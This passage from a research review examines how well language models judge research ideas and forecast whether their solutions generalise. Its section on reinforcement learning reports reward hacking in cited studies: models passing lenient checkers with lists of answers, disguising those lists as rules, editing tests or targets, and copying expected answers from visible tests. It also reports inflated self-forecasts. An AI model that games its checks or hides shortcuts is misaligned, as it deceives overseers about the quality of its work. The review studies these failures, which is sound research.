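Smaller experiments seem easier for models to propose. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent paper and designed cheap follow-up experiments. Most of the experiments were sound, but few opened a new research direction.

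### Judging their own finished work

Models may also misjudge their own completed work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average.

A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this bias would choose poorly between its own solution and a colleague's, even if it could rank its own versions well.

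Bansal and colleagues found no preference for models' own work when models predicted the effects of changes to machine-learning programs. Those models were predicting a measured score, whereas Epoch's tasks have no such score and its staff graded the work by hand. Models may be more inclined to favour their own work when they also have to decide what makes it good.

### Why models can do well on some tests and badly on others

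The model's age explains some of the differences between these results, but not all of them. Claude Opus 5 was near chance at matching the safety researchers' preferences, yet it roughly equalled the best experts at choosing experiments. The two tests differ in what counts as the right answer and in whether the model can learn from experiments:

| Task | What counts as right | Experiments allowed | Evidence about generalisation |
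|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing training methods | Results on new tasks, benchmarks or models | Yes | Direct, but only for the few methods tested |
| Choosing experiments | Hidden test score | Yes | New cases from the same source |
| Comparing safety proposals | Experts' preferences | No | Only through the experts' expectations |
| Spotting unsound proposals | Reviewers' scores | No | Indirect |
| Writing proposals | Similarity to later papers | No | Very little |

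Experiments can make up for weak judgement. Suppose one idea in twenty works. An agent that picks ideas at random needs 45 experiments for a 90% chance of finding one that does:

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ = 0.90

If better judgement raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, 22 experiments are enough, and the agent needs about half the computing time (a compute multiplier of about 2). But nine in ten of the ideas it chooses still fail, so if it can test only one idea, it has just a 10% chance of success. A model can therefore search more efficiently than an expert and still be a poor judge of any single proposal.

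Anthropic similarly suggests that a large number of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste. This works only if the agent can recognise success. If the score is misleading, more attempts give the agent more chances to find a method that exploits the score's weaknesses, as some agents did in the April study. Trying more ideas therefore reduces the need to judge which idea to try, but makes it more important to judge which results will hold elsewhere.

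Expert preferences and later papers cannot settle whether a model has this second kind of judgement, because neither shows what would have happened to the rejected ideas. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a more direct test. The test starts at a point in a long task where an agent could continue in two ways, and both continuations run to the end. A model sees only the work up to that point and must choose the continuation that turned out better. The same design could test transfer if the final score came from new data or a larger model.

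## Training models to judge from recorded outcomes

Once someone has run two candidate solutions to the end, they can use the result to train a judge as well as to test it. Large archives of such results already exist in the logs of past agent runs, the benchmark tables of published papers and the records of training experiments, but they differ in what they recorded and therefore in what a judge can learn from them.

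### Turning past results into a judge

Suppose a developer has 20 programs for each of 50 tasks and knows all their hidden scores. Pairing programs within each task gives 190 pairs per task, or 9,500 in total. The developer shows a model a task and two of its programs, without their scores, and trains it to prefer the one with the better score. The developer then tests the model on tasks kept out of training to see whether what it learned applies beyond the training tasks.

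The test set should contain whole tasks, or everything after a certain date, rather than random pairs. If a program won 15 of its pairs in training, a judge can get the sixteenth right by remembering that program. The collection method can also bias the archive. Foster and colleagues labelled each program with the best hidden score that it or any of its later revisions reached. Their agent had revised the early leaders more often, so those programs had more chances to earn a good label.

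In the standard form of this training, the model reads each candidate separately and gives it a score, s. Training tries to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(s_winner − s_loser), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the winner is better. If the winner scores 2.0 and the loser 1.0, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The model learns most from the pairs it got badly wrong, because the correction is proportional to the probability it gave to the wrong answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

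The loss in pairwise training depends only on the difference between the two scores. Judge H, whose forecasts were all 30 points too high, would have the same loss as a judge with perfect forecasts. Pairwise training can therefore produce a judge that ranks solutions well but is useless for forecasting.

Some judges instead read both candidates together and answer "first" or "second". The loss is then −log of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Reading both lets the model compare details, but its answer may depend on which candidate comes first. Researchers therefore often ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Under this rule, a judge that guesses independently each time scores 25% on average, while one that guesses once and picks the same candidate both times scores 50%.

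### Rewarding honest confidence

To learn forecasting, a judge has to state a number, and the training has to reward an honest one. Suppose a judge believes that a candidate has a 70% chance of passing its hidden tests. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the judge states a probability p, its expected penalty is

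0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.7, the judge's real belief. It rises to 0.30 if the judge claims certainty and to 0.25 if it reports 0.5. Squaring the difference is essential because, without it, reporting 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42 and claiming certainty only 0.30, so training would teach the judge to exaggerate.

The logarithmic score, which is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, also rewards honesty. Ordinary fine-tuning uses this score, so a model trained on recorded outcomes also learns how confident to be. But a model that has memorised its training examples can be certain about all of them, and may stay just as certain about new cases that it gets wrong.

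Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models with the logarithmic score. The models read short research pitches from eight social sciences and predicted which of four tiers the publishing journal belonged to. After training, they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and their most confident predictions were very accurate in every field. An editor could use such a model to sort the pitches it is confident about and send the rest to people. This pattern alone doesn't show that the models are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right. The models were also predicting a journal's standing, not whether a finding holds elsewhere.

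### Learning from published experiments

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a judge on experimental results. In a typical question, the judge reads descriptions of two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules and predicts which one works better across several benchmarks. They used a language model to extract ideas and results from conference papers, and paired only ideas from the same paper so that both had been tested under similar conditions. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them.

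This produced 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs, which people checked against the papers. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024. To keep results from leaking, the researchers required at least one idea in every test pair to be newer than that cutoff and told the extracting model to leave results out of its summaries.

The judge also had a search tool, limited to older papers. The tool looked for work on similar ideas or their components, summarised each paper and discarded the irrelevant ones. On 600 of the test pairs, untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without the tool and 53.0% with it. When the tool returned only abstracts, the score fell to 38.8%, because abstracts made the model favour older ideas.

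Fine-tuning on the recorded winners raised GPT-4.1's score on the full test set from 51.9% to 77.0%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so judging well seems to require knowledge or reasoning ability that the training data doesn't supply. Training GPT-4.1 only on examples of its own written reasoning that reached the right answer didn't help (48.0%).

Wen and colleagues describe untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, as no better than random guessing. This is probably too harsh, because they counted a pair as wrong if the model's answer changed with the order of the two options. Under this rule, a model that answers consistently on 80% of pairs, and is right on 65% of those, would score 52%. Guessing at random on the remaining pairs would raise its accuracy to 62%. Part of the improvement from training may therefore come from greater consistency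 rather than better judgement.

The researchers also asked 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the test pairs. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right on 48.9%. The trained judge was right on 64.4%, or seven more pairs than the experts. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have given 60.0%. The sample is too small to establish that the judge beats good experts, but it shows that experts find these predictions very hard.

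Publication bias is a more serious worry. Authors rarely publish a new method that loses to older ones, and they may tune their own method more carefully than the others. A judge could therefore do well by recognising which idea was the paper's own. Accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, which is evidence against the simplest version of this shortcut, always picking the newer idea.

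A language model also proposed 289 features that might influence the judge, such as how specialised or mathematical an idea is. The judge's accuracy averaged 81.3% when such a feature favoured the winner and 68.5% when it favoured the loser. The judge therefore relies on these features somewhat, unless they are signs of quality, but it is often right even when they favour the loser.

Tests on published papers can't show how the judge handles ideas that would never have been published. The researchers therefore tested it on 33 comparisons from an earlier study, in which experts had spent about 100 hours carrying out each new idea, whether or not it worked. The judge was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

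### A smaller judge tested further afield

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026) that a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, could learn a similar task without a search tool. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, and each question concerned a single benchmark instead of a majority of several. They trained one version of the model to answer directly and another to reason first, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

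The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right in both orders:

| Model | Leaderboards like those in training | Other fields, 2024 or later | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

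The first row mostly measures sensitivity to order. A model that scores 2.7% must be changing its answer on nearly every pair when the order changes. Much of the increase from 20.1% to 77.1% could therefore come from learning to be consistent. The comparison with GPT-5 is more informative, though it may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

The first test was also the easiest to pass by recognising the task. Mule and colleagues kept each idea in either the training set or the test set, but the same leaderboards and years appear in both, so the judge could learn which kinds of method tend to win on a given benchmark. The judge scored lower in a test on other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry. That test included close contests, which the first had left out, so the lower scores don't all reflect poor transfer. But GPT-5 faced the same pairs, and the trained judge's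 lead over it shrank from 16 points to at most 3.

The judge's score on the earlier study's pairs is better evidence that it learned something general. It scored 67.5% without training on any of these pairs, which other researchers had built in a different way. The paper compares this with 51.4% for untrained GPT-4.1, but the trained GPT-4.1 had scored 77% on a slightly smaller version of the same set. Training on similar data, a larger model and the search tool could each explain part of the trained GPT-4.1's lead over the judge.

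The judges' explanations were less reliable than their answers. One version stopped reasoning during training because it could earn the reward without giving any reasoning. The version that transferred best often gave shallow reasons, such as claiming that an idea was "more recent" when the description contained no dates.

### Putting experience in the prompt

A judge can also learn from past results in its prompt, without any training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang and colleagues at Amazon tested this with Claude Opus 5. They used 2,653 records from nine research settings. Each record describes a change to a system and how much it improved or worsened the result. The records took about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 processors to produce.

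In five settings, the judge predicted the effects of new changes with and without records from that same setting. The table compares it with a simple method that averages the results of the most similar past changes:

| Setting | Rank correlation, no records | Simple method | With records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
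| Teaching mathematics to a small model | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a model's responses | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The records raised the average correlation by 0.27. They helped in every setting, but the finding that they mattered more than the choice among 13 models comes only from the first setting. Results from the simple method show that looking up similar changes explains some, but not most, of the gain.

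A better ranking did not always lead to a better choice. When the judge picked three changes out of 16 in the code setting, the records raised its share of the oracle's gain over a random three from 47% to 80%. In the last setting, the records raised that share from 16% to 41%, but the simple method reached 62% despite its lower rank correlation. The simple method was evidently better at finding the few best changes.

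Records from other settings helped less. Wang and colleagues took five settings that involve training small language models and, for each, gave the judge 244 records from the other four. They removed records of changes that closely resembled the test cases. The judge's average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with 0.36 for the simple method. These settings are closely related, so it is unclear whether records of training experiments would help a judge assess changes to a compiler, for example.

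The records also affected ranking and forecasting differently. Records from the same setting cut the average forecast error by 30% to 90%. Records from other settings cut it by only 7% on average, and one model's error grew by 8% even though its ranking improved. A model can evidently learn from other settings which changes tend to work before it learns how much they will help in a new one.

### Training on half a million program runs

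For MLE-World, by contrast, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 497,056 logged runs of machine-learning programs for 17 tasks. The model takes a program, an overview of the data, the installed software and the time limit as input, and predicts what the program will print, including any error message and the validation score. More than half of the training programs had crashed.

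On new programs for the same tasks, the trained model predicted the validation score to within 5% of the real one 78.1% of the time. The best untrained model did so 18.6% of the time. But predicting the median score of past programs for the task, at the same stage of the agent's work, was that accurate 55.2% of the time. Most of the trained model's advantage therefore comes from having learned what scores are usual for a task. The median can't be used to choose between programs, though, because it is the same for every candidate at that stage.

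MLE-World's advantage shrank on tasks it was not trained on. On three such tasks, its predicted output matched the real output for 53.3% of programs, compared with 42.1% for the best untrained model. This lead of 11 percentage points was down from 37 on the tasks it was trained on.

The model's confidence is useful even where its predictions are imperfect. It first predicts which type of error a program will produce, if any, and the probability it gives that answer serves as its confidence. Because training used the logarithmic score, this model also learned its confidence from recorded outcomes, and its accuracy rose with its confidence. Ko and colleagues had an agent actually run a program only when the model's confidence was low or the predicted score was a new best. This cut running time by 30% to 40% with no clear loss of quality. In a separate test, skipping runs at random took more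 running time to reach a similar result.

The best of five ways to use the predictions in a search raised the agent's average percentile from 45.4 to 52.1. However, like the models in *TasteVal*, MLE-World predicts only validation scores. A developer who also scored the logged programs on hidden cases could train the same kind of model to predict the gap between the two scores.

### When new proposals move beyond the records

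A judge trained or prompted with past results may fail when the candidates change. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this while using a judge to train another model. In its system, LM2LM, Qwen3.8-27B proposes ways to improve the training of small language models. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, predicts how much each proposal would help, using records of real experiments in its prompt. Reinforcement learning rewards the proposer for high predictions, while the judge's parameters stay fixed.

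Running every proposal would have been too expensive. The researchers estimate that a typical training run needs 25,600 evaluations, which would cost more than $16 million. But using a judge instead rewards the proposer for proposals that the judge overrates, so the proposer may drift towards them.

With a fixed set of 100 records, the judge's pairwise accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end, well below chance. In one case, the judge predicted that a change to the optimiser (the method that adjusts a model's parameters) would clearly improve a model, but the change made it worse. The share of training proposals for that model that included this change rose from 30% to 79%.

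Lin and colleagues prevented this collapse by running some of the proposals the judge rated highest and adding the real results to its prompt. Pairwise accuracy then stayed at 61% or above, and the share of proposals with the bad change fell to 8%. Checking top-rated proposals led to an average real gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), compared with 10.8 when checking random ones. This is probably because the top-rated proposals include the mistakes that training is about to reinforce.

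The researchers also compared LM2LM with simpler ways to use past experiments. Putting 300 records in the untrained proposer's prompt raised its average gain from −7.9 to 4.0, while fine-tuning it on the same records lowered the gain to −12.2. That fine-tuning taught the proposer to imitate past proposals, good and bad, so the result isn't evidence against training a judge to compare proposals.

In another experiment, the researchers removed every record about the Qwen3 family of models and then tested the proposer on that family. Its proposals improved the models by 53.7 on average, compared with 21.6 for proposals from GPT-6 Sol with records in its prompt. The proposer won only 62.5% of the direct comparisons, so a few large successes probably account for much of the difference. Because the researchers actually ran these proposals, the results are good evidence that the proposer's skill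 transfers. They are only indirect evidence about the judge, because the researchers did not report its accuracy on the unseen family.

### Training on citations, journals and ratings

Experimental results are scarce, so several groups train judges on how people received past research. *IdeaReward (2026)* describes such judges as a way to select research ideas before running the experiments. But a method can attract citations without working on new cases, for example because it is easy to use, its topic is fashionable, or other researchers publish corrections to it.

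*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these efforts. It trained models on about 697,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and rewarded them for picking the paper with more citations. This raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 80.6%, while the best model without this training scored 75.7%. On papers from 2025, which were published after the training period, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 78.2%. Accuracy at predicting which conference submissions had received higher review scores also rose, from 76.8% to 87.7%.

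These are impressive tests of transfer, but they all measure how work is received. In one example, the judge correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data. It reasoned that optimisation algorithms stay relevant for longer, which is a sensible reason to expect more citations but isn't evidence of whether this algorithm works.

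Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained model in 81.5% of comparisons, but other language models decided the winners and nobody carried out the ideas. Using an untrained judge instead gave 73.0%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on the citation data.

Journal standing has a similar limitation. In management research, the best model that Gong and colleagues trained placed 59.2% of pitches in the right journal tier, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and board members. But the researchers had reduced each pitch to its research question and theory, removing the methods and results to isolate the quality of the idea. The model therefore had almost no basis for judging whether a finding would hold in another sample. The researchers call a journal's tier a proxy,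 not a measure of true quality.

Ratings depend even more on who gives them. *TIGER (2026)* trained a separate judge for each of several raters, including language models and two PhD researchers who had each rated 2,000 ideas. A judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted them 9 percentage points better than a judge trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings did. Separate judges are useful for someone who wants ideas to suit a particular taste. But if two raters disagree about which of two methods will work better on new data, each judge will learn its own rater's answer, and at least one will be wrong.

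## Whether training, scale or measurement explains the shortfall

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on published results raised its accuracy at picking the better of two methods from 52% to 77%. Before that, it was evidently judging worse than the available information allowed. There are at least four possible reasons for such a shortfall. Training that rewards models for passing visible tests may worsen their judgement. The models may be too small or too old. Flaws in the measurements may make their judgement look worse than it is. Or the tasks may not contain enough information for anyone to judge well. All four could be partly true, but we should expect different results from each.

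### Training that rewards visible results

During reinforcement learning, developers often reward models for passing tests but seldom give them feedback on how their solutions perform on other cases. If this explains the shortfall, such training should make models fit their solutions to the tests, a stricter reward should prevent that, and feedback on later results should improve the models' judgement.

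Cole and colleagues suggest this is one reason some agents fit their provided cases, but they call it speculative and have not tested it on any model. Zheng and colleagues make the related argument that code in training text usually comes with trivial inputs or abstract descriptions, so models get few examples of how a program behaves on a large, real dataset.

The most direct test of the first two predictions uses puzzles about trains. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A checker that tests the rule only on those trains will also accept a list, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east", which can't classify any other train. A stricter checker renames the trains and cars before it tests the rule.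 A real rule still works, but a list fails because it refers to the old names.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that differed only in which checker decided the reward. Halfway through training, the copy with the lenient checker began to produce lists. By the end, it scored about 3.5 points higher on the lenient checker than on the strict one, on a scale of 10. The copy trained with the strict checker showed almost no difference. The lenient checker therefore caused the behaviour, and training with the strict one prevented it, at least in this model and on this kind of puzzle.

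The strict checker still allows some kinds of overfitting. Suppose the real rule concerns red cars, but every eastbound train in the examples also happens to have a short car and no westbound train does. A rule about short cars would pass both checkers, because renaming the trains doesn't change the lengths of their cars.

Released models only partly fit the explanation. GPT-5 models, which Helff and colleagues presume had this kind of training, produced lists, while older GPT-4 models produced none. Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, produced 13 lists in 1,000 puzzles. Olmo 3 produced none, although it had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

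*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by changing the numbers, the target or the test. Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to cheat.

The researchers then took the models that had not started cheating and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common practice, they had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen2.5-7B cheated more than 96% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did.

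The behaviour carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the models could see up to three tests per problem. Among the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did so by fitting them, for instance by copying in the expected answers, rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. For a version of the model specialised in code, the share rose from 4% to 41%. The exact figures are uncertain, because a small language model classified the solutions and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial. But the models had learned to rewrite tests in one setting and copied answers from tests in another, which suggests that they had picked up a general tendency and not just one technique.

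Khalifa and colleagues reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15% by subtracting points for it during reinforcement learning, but this was still five times the original level. Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning worked better in the number game, where cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any method they tried. Telling the model not to edit the tests also reduced cheating, but the stricter version of the instruction reduced honest success to zero.

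Teaching a model good values does not seem to be enough to stop it from cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of the model gpt-oss-20b to have a particular character, then trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests. They then gave the models new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheating solution could pass. The models still cheated despite the character training.

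Reinforcement learning does not make models narrow in general. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares models trained on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions. With reinforcement learning, the two did almost equally well on the test questions, but with ordinary fine-tuning the difference was large. What models learn through reinforcement learning therefore seems to carry over to new questions, which helps when the reward is right but is a problem when the reward favours fitting the tests.

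All of these experiments test the solutions that models produce, not how well models judge them. A model that lists eastbound trains may still be able to predict that the list will fail on a new train. GPT-5 wrote some of its lists in the form of a rule ("a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1", and so on), which Helff and colleagues interpret as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. If they are right, the model could tell a list from a rule, and the failure was not one of judgement. Neither they nor Khalifa and colleagues asked the models to rank solutions or forecast hidden scores, so the effect of this training on judgement is still unknown.

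The third prediction, that feedback improves judgement, has some support. In an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, researchers offered models nine programming jobs, one after another. A model earned $1 for each accepted job it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that each had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability, and told the model the result of every job it accepted.

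Every model was still overconfident at the ninth offer. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became choosier and earned more, but hardly got better at telling which jobs they could do. A handful of results can show a model that it fails more often than it thought, but gives it much less information about which jobs it will fail. The large gains in ranking from recorded outcomes came with hundreds or thousands of examples.

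### Size, reasoning effort and model generation

A second explanation is that current models are not capable enough, so larger or newer ones will judge better. To test this, researchers need to give different models the same candidate solutions. Otherwise, a stronger model also gets better solutions to judge.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to generate 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks. Three models then picked the attempt most likely to have succeeded at each task. The judges were Qwen3.5-9B itself; Tmax-9B, a version of it trained further on command-line tasks; and GLM-5.2, a much larger model. Separately, each model predicted its own chance of solving each task before starting it.

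| Model | Own success rate, one attempt | Average forecast of own success | Overestimate | Share of the oracle's gain as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | about 80% | 38 points | 28% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | about 77% | 22 points | 31% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | about 86% | 13 points | 53% |

GLM-5.2 was clearly the best at ranking attempts, and it also led on a harder benchmark and on attempts written by the other two models. In one task, only one of the 32 attempts worked. GLM-5.2 found it, while Qwen3.5-9B marked 31 of the 32 as successes, so its pick was no better than random.

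Suvarna and colleagues correctly conclude that small models are more overconfident, but GLM-5.2 overestimated less mainly because it solved more tasks. The average forecasts in the table (the success rate plus the overestimate) differ by only 9 points, while the success rates differ by 31. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the harder benchmark, all three models lowered their forecasts by almost as much as their success rates fell. The forecasts seem to depend on how hard a task is, but too little on the model's own ability.

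Extra training made Tmax-9B better at producing solutions without making it much better at judging them. Its success rate rose by 13 points, but its share of the oracle's gain rose only from 28% to 31%.

GLM-5.2 differs from the small models in size, age and training, so we cannot attribute its advantage as a judge to size alone. More direct evidence on size is mixed. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen models with more than 30 billion parameters were hardly better at comparing programs, though none of the models with a published size used extended reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that larger models were not generally better at telling which tasks they could solve. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) concludes that size helps models estimate uncertain quantities.

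Size has no consistent effect on test-fitting either. In 1,000 train puzzles, GPT-5 produced 4 lists, while the progressively smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano produced 83 and 368. The smaller models may have produced more lists because they could rarely find the real rule, as GPT-5 nano solved only 3% of the hardest puzzles. But in the number game, most models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up cheating far more than those with 3 or 4 billion.

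More reasoning seems to help models compare solutions but not judge how confident they should be. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 5 points more accurate at comparing programs. But in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their success on long coding tasks. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites a finding by Lacombe and colleagues that longer reasoning made models more overconfident.

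More reasoning can also lead a model to find more shortcuts. When Helff and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 mini from low to high, the number of answers that gave lists instead of rules rose from 0 to more than 80. The model also found more real rules, and its success rate on the hardest puzzles rose from 8% to 44%.

Claude models became steadily less overconfident as they became more capable, and seemed to get better at telling which tasks they could solve. GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In *TasteVal*, models have improved at forecasting experimental results since 2024, but much more slowly than at running experiments efficiently.

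The *OWE-Bench* results also suggest that greater ability mostly improves a model's solutions, not its forecasts of how they will score. Claude Fable 5.2 had by far the highest hidden scores, yet its forecast gap of 14.5 points was close to the median of 16.7 for the thirteen models other than Gemini 4 Argon. Argon, in the middle of the ranking, overestimated its hidden scores by three times as much as the much weaker Beam 1.0. If a lack of general ability were the main cause of poor forecasts, the errors should have shrunk towards the top of the ranking.

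### Noise, faulty labels and poor prompts

A third possibility is that flawed measurement makes the judges look worse than they are. Cole and colleagues list noise, differences in scoring and harder hidden cases among the possible causes of a gap without overfitting. If measurement is the problem, judges should do better when researchers correct the labels or ask better questions.

Suppose a judge compares pairs of solutions and is really right with probability a, while the label that says which solution is better is right with probability q. There are only two possible answers, so the judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent,

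observed accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

A judge that is right 70% of the time, scored against labels that are right 90% of the time, gets

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

The formula is easier to interpret as a lead over guessing:

observed accuracy − 0.5 = (2q − 1) × (a − 0.5)

If 90% of the labels are correct, a judge's measured lead over chance shrinks to 80% of its true size, so 20 points become 16. Random label errors pull every judge's measured accuracy towards 50%, but they cannot push a better-than-chance judge below it. They therefore don't explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on only 39% of pairs in the forest-cover task.

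The formula also limits how much noise could be hiding in the main result of Zheng and colleagues, where DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered 61.5% of pairs correctly. Validation scores ordered 72.2% of the same pairs correctly. Even a perfect judge can score no higher than q, so at least 72.2% of the labels must be right. If q were exactly that low, DeepSeek-V3.2's true accuracy would be

0.5 + 0.115 ÷ 0.444 = 0.76

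That is the most favourable case, and it requires validation scores to always identify the better program, which is very unlikely. The true figure is probably much closer to 61.5%, especially since the researchers had dropped pairs without a clear winner.

Noise matters more in software, where the two audits of SWE-bench Verified imply that its tests may be right about as few as 77% of patches. If so, a judge that was right about 90% of patches would appear to be right about only 72%. Answer checkers in mathematics can be unreliable too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit that gave four such checkers answers mathematically identical to the reference answer. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of those answers.

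Random noise cannot explain forecasts that are nearly all too high. Even if luck moved each hidden score in *OWE-Bench* by 30 points in one direction or the other, the average over more than 2,000 runs would typically shift by less than a point. The agents' average overestimate was 21 points. With pass-or-fail results, random errors can even hide overconfidence. If an agent really succeeds 20% of the time and the tests get one result in ten wrong, its measured success rate is

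0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26

Its forecasts would then look 6 points less inflated than they are.

Test errors that all go in one direction can make an accurate forecast look biased. If half of an agent's solutions are correct but the tests reject a fifth of the correct ones, its measured success rate is 40%, and an accurate forecast of 50% looks 10 points too high. This could affect the results of Kaddour and colleagues, because their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks are broken.

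Suppose, as an extreme case, that every agent failed all the broken tasks but had really solved them. Its true success rate would then be 30 points higher than the measured one:

| Agent | Forecast after finishing | Measured success | Overestimate | Overestimate in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 points | 25 points |
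| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 points | 4 points |

The real effect must be smaller, since some of the broken tests are too lenient and the agents surely got some of these tasks wrong, but faulty tests could still account for a substantial part of the overconfidence in this study. This objection applies less to *OWE-Bench*, because its hidden scores come from measurements such as speed and cost, and its builders checked the scoring of each task.

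The wording of the question also affects the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points, though the estimates were still too high. In one example, the patch failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance because it made a small, sensible addition, while the bug-finding reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

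This prompt improved forecasts in two ways, depending on the model. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points), so subtracting a fixed number would have helped as much. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for patches that worked and 16 for those that failed, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. These two models seem to have become better at telling the two kinds of patch apart, but with only 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

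Poor prompting therefore explains some of the shortfall, but it is probably not the main cause. In their prompt, Cole and colleagues had pointed out the difference between provided and hidden cases, and all fourteen models still overestimated their scores on the hidden cases.

### Hidden cases that nobody could foresee

If the tasks leave out information needed to judge which solutions will generalise, the models' failures don't show poor judgement. In that case, skilled people with the same materials should do as badly as the models, and a better description of the hidden cases should help both.

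This clearly happens in some software tasks. For example, in one task, a hidden test for Django's date selector requires the text "0-0-0". Such a case counts as missing information if the unstated requirement was legitimate, and as a measurement error if it wasn't.

Cole and colleagues, by contrast, intended the hidden cases in *OWE-Bench* to be ones an engineer would expect from the task description. Their failure analyses give this some support. One agent built a data store but never tested it at full size, with an unusually large first batch of a million rows. Another, which had to compress a stream of database changes, stopped about an hour early without trying larger, unfamiliar workloads. A third added shortcuts that relied on quirks of its practice data and didn't test them on altered queries. An engineer could have thought of these tests without seeing the hidden cases, although that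 is easier to say after the failures.

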